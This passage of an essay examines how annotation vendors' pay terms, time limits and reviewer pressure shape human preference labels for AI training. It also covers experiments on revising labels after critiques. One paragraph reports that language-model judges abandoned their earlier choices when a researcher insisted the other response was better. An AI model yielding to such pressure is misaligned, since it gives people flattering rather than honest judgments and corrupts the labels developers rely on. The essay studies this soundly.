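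Liu, Cai and colleagues tried their method with 90 people on Prolific, a site that recruits paid research participants. Each person judged which of two chatbot responses was safer in nine pairs, two of which were gold questions. Anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. For 45 of the participants, the gold questions looked like all the others. For the other 45, the same two questions included an instruction such as "select Response 2 to get the bonus". The table shows accuracy on the seven remaining pairs:

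| Type of gold question | Passed both | Failed at least one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like the others | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Contains an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The disguised questions separated good raters from poor ones slightly better. But each of the seven pairs counts for 14 points, so even the larger gap between good and poor raters is less than one answer per person, and with so few participants the difference between the two gaps could easily be chance. Liu, Cai and colleagues also suggest that the disguised questions had a stronger influence on how carefully people worked. The experiment can't show this, because both groups could earn the same bonus. It tests how well gold questions identify careful raters. Testing the bonus itself would require a group without one.

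Two gold questions are also too few for routine use. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend between a few dozen and a hundred, partly because earlier research found that raters can work together to identify a small set. Replacing the questions regularly would help, but each new one needs a trusted answer.

Hiding gold questions among ordinary work also weakens the incentive a bonus provides. Suppose one pair in 20 is gold, and reading a pair carefully takes two minutes longer than guessing. If the rater values her time at $15 an hour, those two minutes cost her 50 cents. Careful reading raises her chance of a correct answer from 50% to 100%, but only one pair in 20 counts, so the bonus would have to be at least $20 per gold question to cover her time. A bonus of 50 cents per gold question would cover only three seconds of extra reading per pair. Raters can easily care more about losing future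 work than about a bonus that small, as the proofreaders who worried about rejection seem to have done.

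## How do annotation vendors pay raters, and what does that reward?

A developer who wants raters to spend two more minutes looking up a date usually can't pay them for it, because a vendor sets their pay. The developer pays the vendor under one contract, and the vendor pays raters under another. Each contract can set a price per task or per hour, so there are four combinations, and who gains from fast work depends on the combination.

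Suppose a careful comparison of two chatbot answers takes 12 minutes and a skimmed one takes 6. With invented prices, a switch from careful work to skimming has these effects:

| Developer pays vendor | Vendor pays rater | Developer's cost per label | Vendor's share per label | Rater's earnings per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 per task | $4 per task | $6 → $6 | $2 → $2 | $20 → $40 |
| $6 per task | $20 an hour | $6 → $6 | $2 → $4 | $20 → $20 |
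| $30 an hour | $20 an hour | $6 → $3 | $2 → $1 | $20 → $20 |
| $30 an hour | $4 per task | $6 → $3 | $2 → −$1 | $20 → $40 |

If the developer pays the vendor per task and the vendor pays raters the same way, a rater who skims and finishes each task in half the time doubles their hourly earnings. The vendor earns the same on each label but finishes sooner, and the developer pays full price for labels that nobody considered carefully.

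If the developer pays per task and raters earn an hourly wage, raters gain nothing by hurrying, but the vendor keeps more of each payment when they work faster. micro1, a vendor that publishes advice for research teams, says this arrangement is used in many cases and gives vendors a strong reason to rush raters and stretch the agreed quality standard. It advises developers to ask how their vendor pays raters.

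If both contracts are hourly, the developer saves money when raters work fast, and the vendor loses billable hours unless the developer spends the savings on more labels. It makes little sense for a vendor to bill by the hour and pay raters per label, because it would lose money on every label that a rater rushed.

A limit on paid time can turn an hourly wage back into a price per task. Mercor's *Incentive Structures*, a guide from a vendor that recruits professionals to train AI, recommends hourly pay but lists a maximum paid time per task as one way to discourage slow work. If the limit is 8 minutes and the wage is $20 an hour, the careful rater in the example earns $2.67 for 12 minutes of work, or $13.33 an hour, while a colleague who skims still earns $20 an hour.

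### Rates, time limits and unpaid hours

Advertised pay varies widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports a rate of $400 an hour for attorneys in October 2026. Mercor has offered up to $250 an hour to dermatologists and $150 to poets, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*.

Ordinary raters earn far less. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a median wage of $15 an hour among 160 US data workers surveyed between April and July 2025. AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company, and TechEquity, a campaign group, ran the survey. They recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, so people with complaints may be overrepresented.

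Scale AI recruits many of its raters through a platform called Outlier. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on interviews with more than 50 people who worked for Outlier and its competitors. One British rater earned $15 an hour for 36 hours of work but nothing for 12 hours of training, which reduced the real rate to $11.25 an hour. Others said they could continue past a task's time limit only at a lower rate. On some projects, they earned nothing if they hadn't finished when the extra time ran out.

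These accounts resemble the claims in a lawsuit that Steve McKinney, a former Outlier rater, filed in December 2024. New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025) reports his allegation that Scale promised $25–40 an hour, then cut or refused pay for work that exceeded set time limits. King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline* reports that Scale has agreed to a $12.5 million settlement, which has preliminary court approval and covers people who worked in California between December 2020 and February 2026. Scale denied liability, and no court decided whether the allegations were true before the case settled.

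Surge AI, whose clients include Meta and OpenAI, has faced a similar suit since May 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit*, 2025). The plaintiffs' lawyers at Clarkson Law Firm write in *AI Taskers and Trainers* that both suits claim unpaid training time, and that people who contacted the firm described losing all their pay for a task when they missed an unrealistic time limit. That is one side's account of an unresolved case.

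Google obtains ratings through contractors, including GlobalLogic and Telus. GlobalLogic's "super raters" checked and rewrote answers from Google's AI products. GlobalLogic first paid them $28–32 an hour and later hired others through outside firms at $18–22, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*. A Telus rater in the union survey said the company paid $12–14 an hour.

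Many of these raters, like 69% of all survey respondents, work to an "average estimated time" for each task. Another Telus rater described having five minutes to review a YouTube video that could last three hours, with no pay for extra time. At $14 an hour, the task pays $1.17 however long it takes, so a rater who spends ten minutes on it earns $7 an hour.

Such limits can tighten during a project, as they have at Mercor. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng), draws on interviews with more than 30 workers. Nearly all described growing demands, shorter time limits and falling pay as projects went on. One saw the limit for a task fall from 8 hours to 5 and then to 3.5. Another moved to a nearly identical but harder project that paid $8 an hour less.

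Prolific is better known as a source of research participants than as an annotation vendor. The union survey lists it among respondents' employers but doesn't report its terms separately. Liu, Cai and colleagues offered Prolific participants a bonus, but only for one short study, so it is limited evidence about months of rating.

Advertised rates also leave out time that raters spend looking for work or qualifying for it. In the union survey, 26% said they were not paid for training and 53% said they were not paid for qualification tests. TIME reports an older study in which 250 workers on five platforms spent 26.8% of their time on unpaid activities. The British Outlier rater spent 25% of their time on unpaid training alone.

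### Skimming answers and skipping tasks

Suppose a rater is paid for five minutes on the Suez pair. She needs four minutes to read both histories and three more to check the dates. She earns nothing for the last two minutes, and exceeding the limit may count against her. She can finish on time if she skips the check and picks whichever history reads better.

More than half of the survey respondents with estimated times said the times were often too short for accurate work. The rater who described the YouTube videos said the limit made him rush. But the evidence linking time limits to skimming still comes from workers' accounts, because the survey did not measure how much respondents read or how many errors they missed. Mercor and micro1 agree that per-task pay encourages raters to rush, but both sell hourly work and neither provides data. The closest experimental evidence is Mason and Watts's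 finding that higher fixed fees led people to do more tasks but not to do them better, though their workers were solving puzzles.

The evidence that raters avoid long tasks is also self-reported, but it is somewhat better because it includes frequencies. More than 60% of respondents said they at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them to someone else because the time allowed was too short, and 33% said they did so frequently every week. Mercor warns that per-task pay can lead raters to avoid long tasks, leaving a dataset with too many short, easy items. A reward model trained on it would have little data on the long answers that are hardest to judge.

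Skipping can also be the honest choice when a rater lacks the expertise to judge a specialized answer. Google's raters used to skip such answers, but in late 2024, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Google began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. A rater without medical training might then approve a drug recommendation because it is clear and polite, and a plain preference label would not show that she had ignored the dosage.

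### Rating for the reviewer

Vendors often score raters' work and can suspend or remove people whose scores are low. At the survey's median wage and hours, a rater earns $435 a week. If a disputed label creates even a 1% risk of losing four weeks of work, the rater's expected loss is about $17, far more than an accuracy bonus of a few cents. The threat is realistic, since 31% of respondents said a vendor had suspended them, and 88% of those received no pay during the suspension.

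A rater in this position does best to submit the label her reviewer would choose. Suppose she prefers the answer that offers plain condolences to the user whose dog has died, but her reviewer usually marks long answers higher. She can protect her score by choosing the long answer. A developer might then see high agreement between raters and reviewers and conclude that the labels are reliable, when raters have only learned the reviewers' preferences.

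The guidelines can have a similar effect. If they list completeness as a criterion and don't mention sympathy, the long condolences are easier to defend, whichever reply the rater prefers. One GlobalLogic worker described having to reach 97% accuracy with instructions that did not cover many of the answers she rated. In the survey, 86% of respondents said the standards for staying in good standing were somewhat or very unclear.

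Unclear standards could also make raters more cautious or more frustrated. The evidence that raters copy reviewers is also indirect. A former Outlier rater with business expertise said that a reviewer without it had marked their answer down. Managers then suggested that the rater do more good tasks to raise their average score instead of dealing with an appeal. This account shows why a rater might give in to a reviewer, but it doesn't show how many raters do.

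Scale AI's *Outlier Updates to Empower Contributors* (2025) announced a pilot feature that lets raters ask for more context about the feedback they receive. It also promised "additional earning opportunities" for top contributors, without explaining how Scale chooses those contributors. Better feedback should help raters correct real mistakes, but it can also teach them what a particular reviewer likes.

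Removing raters for slow work can also hide problems from the vendor. One Mercor worker told 凤凰网 that people who said in the project's chat channel that a task had taken too long were sometimes gone the next day. This worker began turning off the time-tracking software while reading instructions, and worked unpaid after reaching the limit. micro1 recommends checking raters' hours against the project average. If several raters hide their reading time, that average will be too low, and raters who log all their time will look slow.

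### Letting a chatbot do the rating

A chatbot can compare two answers in seconds, so using one helps a rater earn more from per-task pay or meet an hourly target. After the time limit on her tasks fell to 3.5 hours, one Mercor worker turned off the monitoring software and asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot to help her write questions that AI models would fail to answer. She then asked another chatbot to make the text sound more human. She was writing prompts rather than comparing answers, but a rater under the same pressure could use the same shortcut.

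Evidence that raters do this goes beyond such personal accounts. In the Mint article, a Mercor spokeswoman said some contractors had been caught using AI to critique AI. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* describes internal Scale documents, obtained by the magazine Inc., about a project for Google between March 2023 and April 2024. The documents record gibberish, false information and "GPT-generated thought processes" from contributors, and include advice to supervisors to check submissions with software that tries to detect AI-written text. Former contractors said many of the people responsible still got paid. Scale called the story inaccurate and said it had removed spam before delivery.

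This evidence doesn't show what share of preference labels come from chatbots. It also doesn't show that time pressure is the main cause, since some contributors to the Google project seem to have joined just to get paid for fake work. Detection software is little help with preference labels, because a click on A contains no text to examine.

Gold questions may not catch chatbot use either. If a developer builds them from pairs on which a reward model is very certain, as Liu, Cai and colleagues do, a chatbot would probably answer most of them correctly. A rater who copies the chatbot's answers could then pass every check without recording any of her own preferences.

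### What per-task pay does well

Per-task pay makes the cost of a dataset predictable. At $6 each, 100,000 labels cost $600,000. At $30 an hour, the same labels would cost $400,000 if raters average 8 minutes per label and $800,000 if they average 16. Mercor concedes this, but adds that vendors may need weeks to agree on a per-task price, then have to renegotiate it when the instructions change.

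Paying per label also rewards skill. A historian who immediately recognizes 1896 as the wrong year for the Suez Canal earns as much for the label as someone who needs ten minutes to check it, whereas an hourly wage would pay the slower rater more. A rater caring for a child can also stop halfway through the morning without accounting for the time. Respondents to the union survey, especially those with disabilities or caring responsibilities, valued flexible hours.

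These advantages depend on a fair price, which is hard to set. The Nation gives the example of a $50 assignment that might take 6 hours ($8.33 an hour) or 16 ($3.13 an hour). Many vendors classify their raters as independent contractors, and minimum-wage law would not make up the difference for them.

The main weakness of hourly pay is that it gives raters no reason to finish quickly. Mercor acknowledges this, and recommends hiring good people and watching for unusually slow ones. But Mercor and micro1 charge a percentage of what raters earn, so they would also make more money from slow work. Their argument that bad labels cost a developer more than a slightly higher wage is plausible, but neither company offers a comparison of labels produced under the two kinds of pay.

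Vendors commonly use surveillance to try to prevent slow work and false time reports. The software that Mercor's raters must install tracks their activity and prompts them to say whether they have been working if they stop typing for a few minutes. A rater thinking about a difficult comparison can look idle. Vendors may deduct time that the software classifies as unproductive, which gives raters a reason to keep typing when they should be reading.

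The recordings can also leak. After a data breach at Mercor, at least seven lawsuits alleged that the breach exposed material including screenshots of contractors' computers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). Mercor disputes the claims. Close monitoring can also weaken a vendor's legal case for treating raters as contractors, because California presumes that workers are employees unless the company proves, among other things, that it doesn't control how they work.

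An hourly contract doesn't guarantee hours either. Uber recruited one person to train Google's AI at $150 an hour but never gave them any work, according to a Business Insider story republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. In Longreads, the screenwriter Ruth Fowler describes being hired for and dismissed from seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. Raters who expect a project to end within days have little reason to study its guidelines closely, especially if that time is unpaid.

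### Pay terms that never reach the dataset

Papers that describe preference datasets rarely explain these terms in full, and there seems to be no systematic count of how many do. One likely reason is that vendors keep the terms secret. Mercor argues that a vendor with a fixed price per task benefits from hiding how little it spends on raters and reviews. Mercor is criticizing its competitors, but the incentive is real, because a developer who knew the vendor's costs could demand a lower price.

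Raters can't easily supply the missing information. Outlier requires them to sign non-disclosure agreements, and many don't know which developer they are working for. The developer may know only what it pays the vendor, so its researchers might be unable to report time limits or removal rules.

Publishing only the hourly rate would not show what the pay rewards. "$15 an hour" could describe a rater with unlimited reading time or one who earns nothing after five minutes. Whitfill and Slocum disclosed their labelers' agreement bonus as well as the hourly wage, which is more informative.

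Missing terms can also lead users to misinterpret patterns in the data. If a vendor halves the time limit midway through a project, raters may start choosing whichever answer looks better at a glance. A developer who sees only the labels might conclude that people's preferences had changed. Different time limits or review rules could have caused the gap between the two vendors' grades in NVIDIA's dataset, and nobody can rule them out from the grades alone.

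## Why can pay make a rater look stubborn or compliant after a critique?

A dataset with missing pay terms is especially hard to interpret if raters could revise their labels. Suppose a rater picks response A, reads a critique that favours B, and keeps her label. She may have stayed with A because nobody pays her to reread the two responses, but the developer may conclude that the critique was weak or that she holds her view firmly. Keeping a label for reasons other than the weight of the argument is *apparent stubbornness*, and changing it for such reasons is *apparent compliance*.

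### Reasons to keep or change a label

At least six things can affect the final label, and each can push it either way:

| Cause | Why she might keep A | Why she might switch to B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the argument | The critique ignores the wrong date in B | The critique points out an error she missed |
| Cost of re-reading | Keeping A lets her move on | Accepting the critique lets her move on |
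| Default button | The form has A selected | The form has B selected |
| Fear of a reviewer | The vendor may count a change as a mistake | The reviewer may agree with the critique |
| Wish to please | She thinks the developer wants consistent raters | She takes the critique as a hint that she was wrong |
| Weak memory | She assumes she had a good reason for A | She can't remember why she chose A |

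Several of these factors can act together. The effort of re-reading affects whether she looks at the responses again, and the default can determine which label she submits if she doesn't. She also judges for herself how much weight an argument deserves, so a well-written but false critique can change her honest opinion.

### The price of two unpaid minutes

Suppose a rater earns $1 for a task that takes four minutes, which works out to $15 an hour. An honest re-reading after the critique takes two more minutes, which the vendor doesn't pay for. She could have done half of another task in that time, so re-reading costs her 50 cents. If she re-reads every time, her earnings fall to $10 an hour.

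Suppose also that her first label has a 70% chance of being correct and that re-reading raises this to 80%. If a correct final label earns a bonus of B dollars, re-reading earns her an extra 0.10 × B on average. The bonus must therefore be at least $5 to cover her time. If the developer checks only one label in ten, the bonus must be at least $50 for each checked label, or fifty times what the task pays.

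The required bonus depends heavily on how much a second look helps:

| Pair | Chance of being correct, before and after re-reading | Bonus needed, every label checked | Bonus needed, one in ten checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The critique names a date she can look up | 70% → 95% | $2 | $20 |
| Ordinary pair | 70% → 80% | $5 | $50 |
| Two very similar responses | 55% → 60% | $10 | $100 |

Raters therefore have the least reason to re-read close pairs, where their first labels are also the least reliable.

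Paying directly for the two minutes of re-reading would be much cheaper. It would cost the developer 50 cents per label, whereas a $5 bonus for each correct label costs an average of $4 per label if 80% are correct. But a rater who receives a flat 50 cents can take the money without re-reading.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, derive a similar rule for people who can either accept an AI's answer or work out their own. Someone who cares only about the payoff accepts the AI's answer when

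chance the AI is right ≥ chance she would be right − (cost of effort / stake)

where the stake is the reward for a correct answer plus any penalty for a wrong one. With an effort cost of 50 cents and a stake of $5, the last term is 0.10. A rater who would be right 80% of the time accepts an AI that is right only 70% of the time. If the stake falls to $2, she accepts one that is right 55% of the time. She knows all these probabilities, so better information about the AI would not change her decision. A rater who has already recorded a label also has another shortcut, which is to keep it.

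If the bonus is too small, the rater chooses the quickest option. When keeping her label takes one click and changing it requires a written reason, she stays at A and looks stubborn. With the same opinion, she would switch to B and look compliant if accepting the critique took one click and disagreeing required a rebuttal.

The form can affect even a rater who forms a view without re-reading. Suppose the critique leaves her 60% sure that B is better, but switching to B requires a minute of typing, and she values that minute at 25 cents. Switching would raise her chance of being correct from 40% to 60%, so she needs a bonus of at least $1.25 for a correct label, or $12.50 if the developer checks one label in ten.

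These predictions use invented numbers and assume the rater cares only about money. A rater who takes pride in the work may re-read without being paid to. No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned preference raters to different pay terms, shown them a critique of their label, and counted the revisions. The closest experiments test parts of these predictions.

### When disagreeing takes more work

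Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, varied the effort needed to reject an AI's answer. They showed 2,784 online annotators ten tables of company greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a figure supposedly extracted by an AI, though the researchers had chosen the figures and made some wrong. Annotators marked each figure as correct or incorrect. Half the annotators also had to type the right figure whenever they chose "incorrect". Everyone received the same fee, so the typing was unpaid.

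Annotators who had to type rejected fewer figures. They accepted more of the wrong ones, as the re-reading model predicts, but they also rejected fewer of the right ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% versus 66%), but the difference disappeared in a fuller statistical analysis. The extra work therefore changed the kind of errors in the dataset without clearly making the dataset worse. Beck and colleagues describe the tendency to avoid the extra work as weak.

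Half of the annotators could also win a 75 pence bonus by finishing among the most accurate 10%, but this made no meaningful difference. An average annotator could expect only 7.5 pence from the bonus, or less than a penny per table, so the model would predict little effect.

The annotators' attitudes mattered more. The researchers had surveyed just under half of them about AI and automation a week earlier. Those with more favourable views accepted more wrong figures, and attitudes predicted performance better than demographics did. A rater may look compliant because they trust AI, whatever the pay terms.

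### Reviewers and the wish to please

Fear of a reviewer can easily outweigh the effort of re-reading. Suppose a rater believes that rejecting a reviewer's critique carries a 1% risk of losing four weeks of work, an expected loss of about $17 at the union survey's median earnings. Even if she is 90% sure that A is correct, she needs an accuracy bonus of about $22 to justify keeping A, or about $220 if the developer checks one label in ten. The same fear can make her stick with A if the vendor treats a revision as proof that her first label was careless.

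Raters can want to please the developer even when they face no threat. If a critique appears only after some labels, they may reasonably take it as a sign that the developer disagrees with them. Showing a critique after every label, and telling raters that this happens every time, would remove that hint.

Compliance can also occur without pay. *Aligning to Illusions* reports a test in which thirteen older language models acted as judges, each choosing between two responses. The researcher then wrote that the other response was much better and asked the model to reconsider. The median model accepted this claim in 91.4% of trials. When the researcher instead calmly told the model that it had chosen the other response, most of the models nearly always corrected the mistake. So these models could retrieve their earlier choice but still abandoned it under pressure. Replacing human raters with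 such models would remove the effects of pay but could still produce compliant labels.

### Can a bonus make people resist bad advice?

In the closest test with paid raters, *Human-AI Complementarity*, Google DeepMind researchers Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people on Prolific whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. Some raters saw an AI fact-check, with several warnings that it could be misleading. Raters in the bonus groups earned an extra payment equal to their hourly rate if they judged at least six sentences and got at least 80% right.

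The bonus slowed raters down but did not clearly improve their overall accuracy. On the 280 sentences the AI was least confident about, unassisted raters scored 67.3% without the bonus and 68.9% with it. Raters who saw search results and quotations scored 73.3% without it and 72.4% with it. The bonus did help unassisted raters on sentences the AI had judged wrongly, raising their accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1%. But even with the bonus, raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did significantly worse on these sentences than unassisted raters.

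This result doesn't refute the re-reading model. Jain and colleagues paid by the hour, so raters lost no pay by checking a sentence again, with or without a bonus. Many may also have thought the 80% target was out of reach. But the result suggests that unpaid time isn't the main reason people follow a wrong fact-check. Raters probably weren't trying to please either, since the instructions told them to be critical. Many probably found the AI's reasoning convincing.

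What the AI shows raters can matter more than a bonus. Search results and quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict was right, and did not measurably lower it when the verdict was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but lowered it below the unassisted level when the AI was wrong. A critique that presents evidence without saying which answer is better might therefore produce less compliance. But the benefit may not last. When Jain and colleagues repeated the test with more practised raters, the evidence no longer helped, and showing the full fact-check with the AI's confidence reduced accuracy.

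Other experiments found larger effects of money. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) gave each participant a low bonus for half of the study and a high one for the other half. Jain and colleagues cite it as evidence that higher incentives reduce over-reliance, an effect their own study did not reproduce. Participants who experience both bonuses can compare them, as Yin and colleagues' workers seem to have done.

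In an experiment by Shaw and Nave, 450 people solved reasoning problems with access to a chatbot that sometimes gave wrong answers. One group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and immediately learned whether each answer was right. When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the other group. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, so they were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. But Shaw and Nave introduced the money and the feedback together, and people might have learned when to doubt the chatbot from the feedback alone.

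Another of their experiments fits the re-reading model less well. A limit of 30 seconds per problem cut accuracy from 51.9% to 38.9% on questions where the chatbot was available. The model predicts that people in a hurry will accept more advice, but those who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%). Most people may have accepted the answers without checking them even when they had plenty of time.

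Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested monetary incentives without feedback. They asked participants about visual details in films and let them answer "I don't know". They chose questions that the study's AI nearly always got wrong. In the paid groups, a correct answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents, and "I don't know" paid nothing.

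In the experiment that reminded people of the money before every question, those with access to the AI asked for its advice on 4.53 of the six questions, down from 5.27 without stakes. Their accuracy rose from 11% to 16%, and their share of "I don't know" answers rose from 2% to 8%. With the same stakes but no access to the AI, people answered "I don't know" 41% of the time. Money made people more careful, but it offset only a small part of the AI's influence.

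The confidence ratings from another of these experiments suggest why. Among people with money at stake, average confidence was 73.5 with the AI available and 37.7 without it, so they seem to have believed the advice. A rater who accepts a critique just to finish sooner has no reason to feel surer afterwards, so asking for her confidence before and after the critique could help show whether it persuaded her.

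Paying people to act independently can create a different problem. Holstein and colleagues gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted pictures. For each picture, they could accept an AI's label or solve it themselves. The results depended on the payment rule:

| Pay for a correct answer | Accepted the AI's label | Solved it, but gave the AI's answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
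| 6p either way | 50.5% | 17.3% | 64.3% |
| 3p, plus 3p for solving it | 13.0% | 45.4% | 63.2% |
| 3p, plus 6p for solving it when the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 31.8% | 65.3% |

Under the second rule, people rarely accepted the AI's label, but they often chose to "solve" the picture and then entered the same answer. Some of these matches must reflect real effort, because a careful person will often agree with a correct AI. But participants also wrote that they chose to solve pictures just to collect the bonus. Similarly, if a vendor paid raters extra for resisting critiques, they could keep their original labels more often without thinking any harder.

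The third rule worked better because it directed effort to the pictures on which people tend to outperform the AI. Accuracy on those pictures rose from 49.9% under the first rule to 57.3% under the third.

In all these experiments, people saw or could request the AI's answer before giving their own. They had no earlier label to defend, so the results are better evidence about compliance than about stubbornness.

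### Second answers on a fixed fee

Kobayashi, Morita and colleagues let people revise a first answer in *An Empirical Study on Short- and Long-Term Effects of Self-Correction* (2018). They paid every worker about $1 for completing the whole set, rather than using the payment rule Shah and Zhou had designed for such tasks.

In the first experiment, 196 workers in Japan matched pictures of birds to one of four similar species. Half then saw an answer from one of the most accurate workers in the other group. The other half could reconsider but saw no other answer. Accuracy rose among the workers who saw another answer and stayed the same among the rest. In the second experiment, 191 workers matched paintings to one of four artists, then saw either the correct answer or a random one. Accuracy rose only among those who saw correct answers. On average, about 10% of workers changed their answer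 in the bird experiment and about 25% in the painting experiment.

These rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often workers disagreed with the answer on the screen. On a test before the bird experiment, workers were right about 83% of the time, so most of them had little to correct, and changing 10% of their answers could have covered a large share of their mistakes. On the equivalent test for paintings, they were right only about 36% of the time. If their accuracy was similar during the experiment, they disagreed with the answer on the screen for well over half of the paintings. Since they changed only 25% of their answers, they usually kept their own when they disagreed. They may have had reasons to distrust the answer on the screen, or they may have wanted to finish.

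Kobayashi and colleagues acknowledge that some workers may have copied whatever answer they saw. Most workers can't have done this, because a worker who copied every random answer would be right only 25% of the time, and average accuracy did not fall in the group shown random answers. But if one worker in ten did, the average would fall by only about one percentage point, which would be easy to miss.

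The experiments show that people on a fixed fee will revise some answers, and that good information improves their revisions. They can't show how pay affects the number of revisions, because every group was paid on the same terms. The researchers also excluded workers who scored 25% or less on one of the later bird tests or failed the gold questions in the painting experiment. This reduced noise in the results, but it also removed some of the people most likely to choose whichever response let them finish fastest.

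### Defending a choice she never made

Keeping a label can show conviction only if the rater knows what she chose and why. The human experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* tested this with 50 Prolific participants, who each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After some choices, participants saw their chosen response on a new page and were asked to justify it. On four trials each, they instead saw the response they had rejected, under a heading that presented it as their choice.

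Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected by this measure. Of the 50 participants, 39 missed all four. This failure to notice a switch is called choice blindness, and earlier experiments found similar rates when people chose between photographs of faces. But the justifications show that the 91% includes several different reactions:

| Justification | Share of the 200 swaps |
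|---|---|
| Said that this was not the response they had chosen | 9.0% |
| Gave reasons that fit the original choice | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fit the swapped response | 21.0% |
| Too vague to match either | 35.5% |

About a fifth of the swaps were the clearest cases of people defending the wrong response. One participant had chosen an answer explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the swapped answer as specific and accurate, although it contained factual errors. Other participants gave reasons that fit their original choice, so they had kept some memory of it even though they did not object to the swap.

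Some participants may have noticed the swaps and said nothing. In a questionnaire afterwards, nine people described the swaps although they had not objected to any. Objecting took effort, and they had little obvious reason to bother. The apparent failure of memory could therefore partly be a way to finish sooner.

A form that displays "You chose A" may create a conviction that the developer then mistakes for the rater's original preference. If a software error makes the form show the wrong label, some raters will defend that label too. Asking again later may not recover the original preference. *Aligning to Illusions* cites earlier work in which swapping people's choices of faces influenced their later choices. The experiment probably overstates the risk for forms that keep both responses on the screen, since its justification page showed only one.

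Higher stakes might not reduce choice blindness, the failure to notice that one's choice has been swapped. In *Can chocolate cure blindness?*, Somerville and McGowan (2016) tested children aged 8 to 12. Choice blindness was common for faces, but only 10–20% failed to notice when the researchers swapped a chocolate they had chosen. Children who would receive their chosen chocolate were no more likely to notice the swap than those who would not. Most noticed anyway, so a reward had little room to help. The result also may not apply to adults comparing long texts.

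### Wrong labels on close pairs

*Aligning to Illusions* also tested how reversing some training labels affects reward models, using about 160,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Reversing 16.3% of labels at random halved the smaller model's average score gap between preferred and rejected responses. Halving the larger model's gap took 32.6%. Accuracy was much less sensitive, falling only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of labels were reversed, so a developer watching accuracy alone could miss the problem.

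Which labels were wrong mattered more than the number. The table shows how often the smaller model preferred a different response from the one it preferred after training on the original labels:

| Labels reversed | Changed preferences |
|---|---|
| 10%, at random | 11% |
| 30%, at random | 20% |
| 30%, the clearest pairs | 23% |
| 30%, the closest pairs | 40% |
| 50%, at random | 44% |

Reversing the labels on the closest 30% of pairs did almost as much damage as reversing half of all labels at random, which removes all information from the dataset. The larger model showed the same contrast between close and clear pairs.

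The re-reading model predicts that raters paid per task will skip the second look most often on close pairs, where it improves their labels least. Memory may also be weakest on close pairs, but the evidence is mixed. The AI judges in *Aligning to Illusions* were more likely to accept a false account of their choice when their preference was weak, but Somerville and McGowan found that the strength of children's preferences among the chocolates made no difference.

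Careless raters would still do less harm than this test suggests, because the researcher reversed every label in the closest group, while raters who guess would get only about half of them wrong. Misleading critiques could bring the harm closer to the test's level if they all favoured the same kind of response, such as the longer one, and if accepting them were the quickest way to finish the task.

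## How can payment reward honest revision after a critique?

A developer who shows raters a critique wants each rater to honestly report her own opinion before reading it and her considered opinion afterward. Paying only for the final label gives her little reason to think before she sees the critique, while docking her pay for changing a label gives her a reason to ignore a good argument.

Shah and Zhou (2016), in *No Oops, You Won't Do It Again*, designed a payment rule for a simple version of this problem, in which each question has two possible answers:

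1. The rater answers every question.
2. Where her answer differs from a reference answer, she sees the reference. It comes from other workers or an imperfect algorithm, so it may be wrong.
3. She keeps her answer or changes it.
4. The developer pays her according to what she did at both stages on hidden gold questions.

A reference answer contains no argument, but it gives the rater the same choice as a critique does.

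### Why a penalty for copying spoils the first answer

In their reply to reviewers at ICML, which published the paper, Shah and Zhou cite psychological research showing that people tend to copy an answer because copying is easy. Their rule therefore sets a threshold, T, above 50%. A rater should switch to the reference answer only if she is more than T sure that it is right.

To get raters to switch answers only when they are at least 75% sure that the reference is right, a developer has to pay less for a correct answer that the rater switched to than for one she gave from the start. Suppose the first earns 33 cents, the second earns $1, and a wrong final answer earns nothing. When she is 75% sure that the reference is right, switching and keeping her answer both earn about 25 cents on average, so switching pays more only when she is surer than that.

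But this penalty can make her first answer dishonest. Suppose a rater is 55% sure that A is the correct choice in the Suez example, and the reference is another rater's answer. She expects him to pick A 40% of the time. If he does, she will conclude that he checked the dates, and she will be certain of A. If he picks B, she will be 75% sure of B. Her average earnings are:

| First answer | Reference is A (40% chance) | Reference is B (60% chance) | Average |
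|---|---|---|---|
| A (honest) | 100¢ | 25¢ | 55¢ |
| B | 33¢ | 75¢ | 58¢ |

The rater does better by starting with B, even though she thinks A is more likely to be correct, because the penalty for switching gives her a reason to base her first answer on what she expects the reference to be.

Shah and Zhou prove that no payment rule can avoid this for every rater while keeping the threshold above 50%. Their rule instead guarantees an honest first answer only from raters whose confidence exceeds 50% by some margin, which they call slack. In the example, the slack is about 7 points, so nobody who is more than 57% sure of an answer can gain by starting with the other one.

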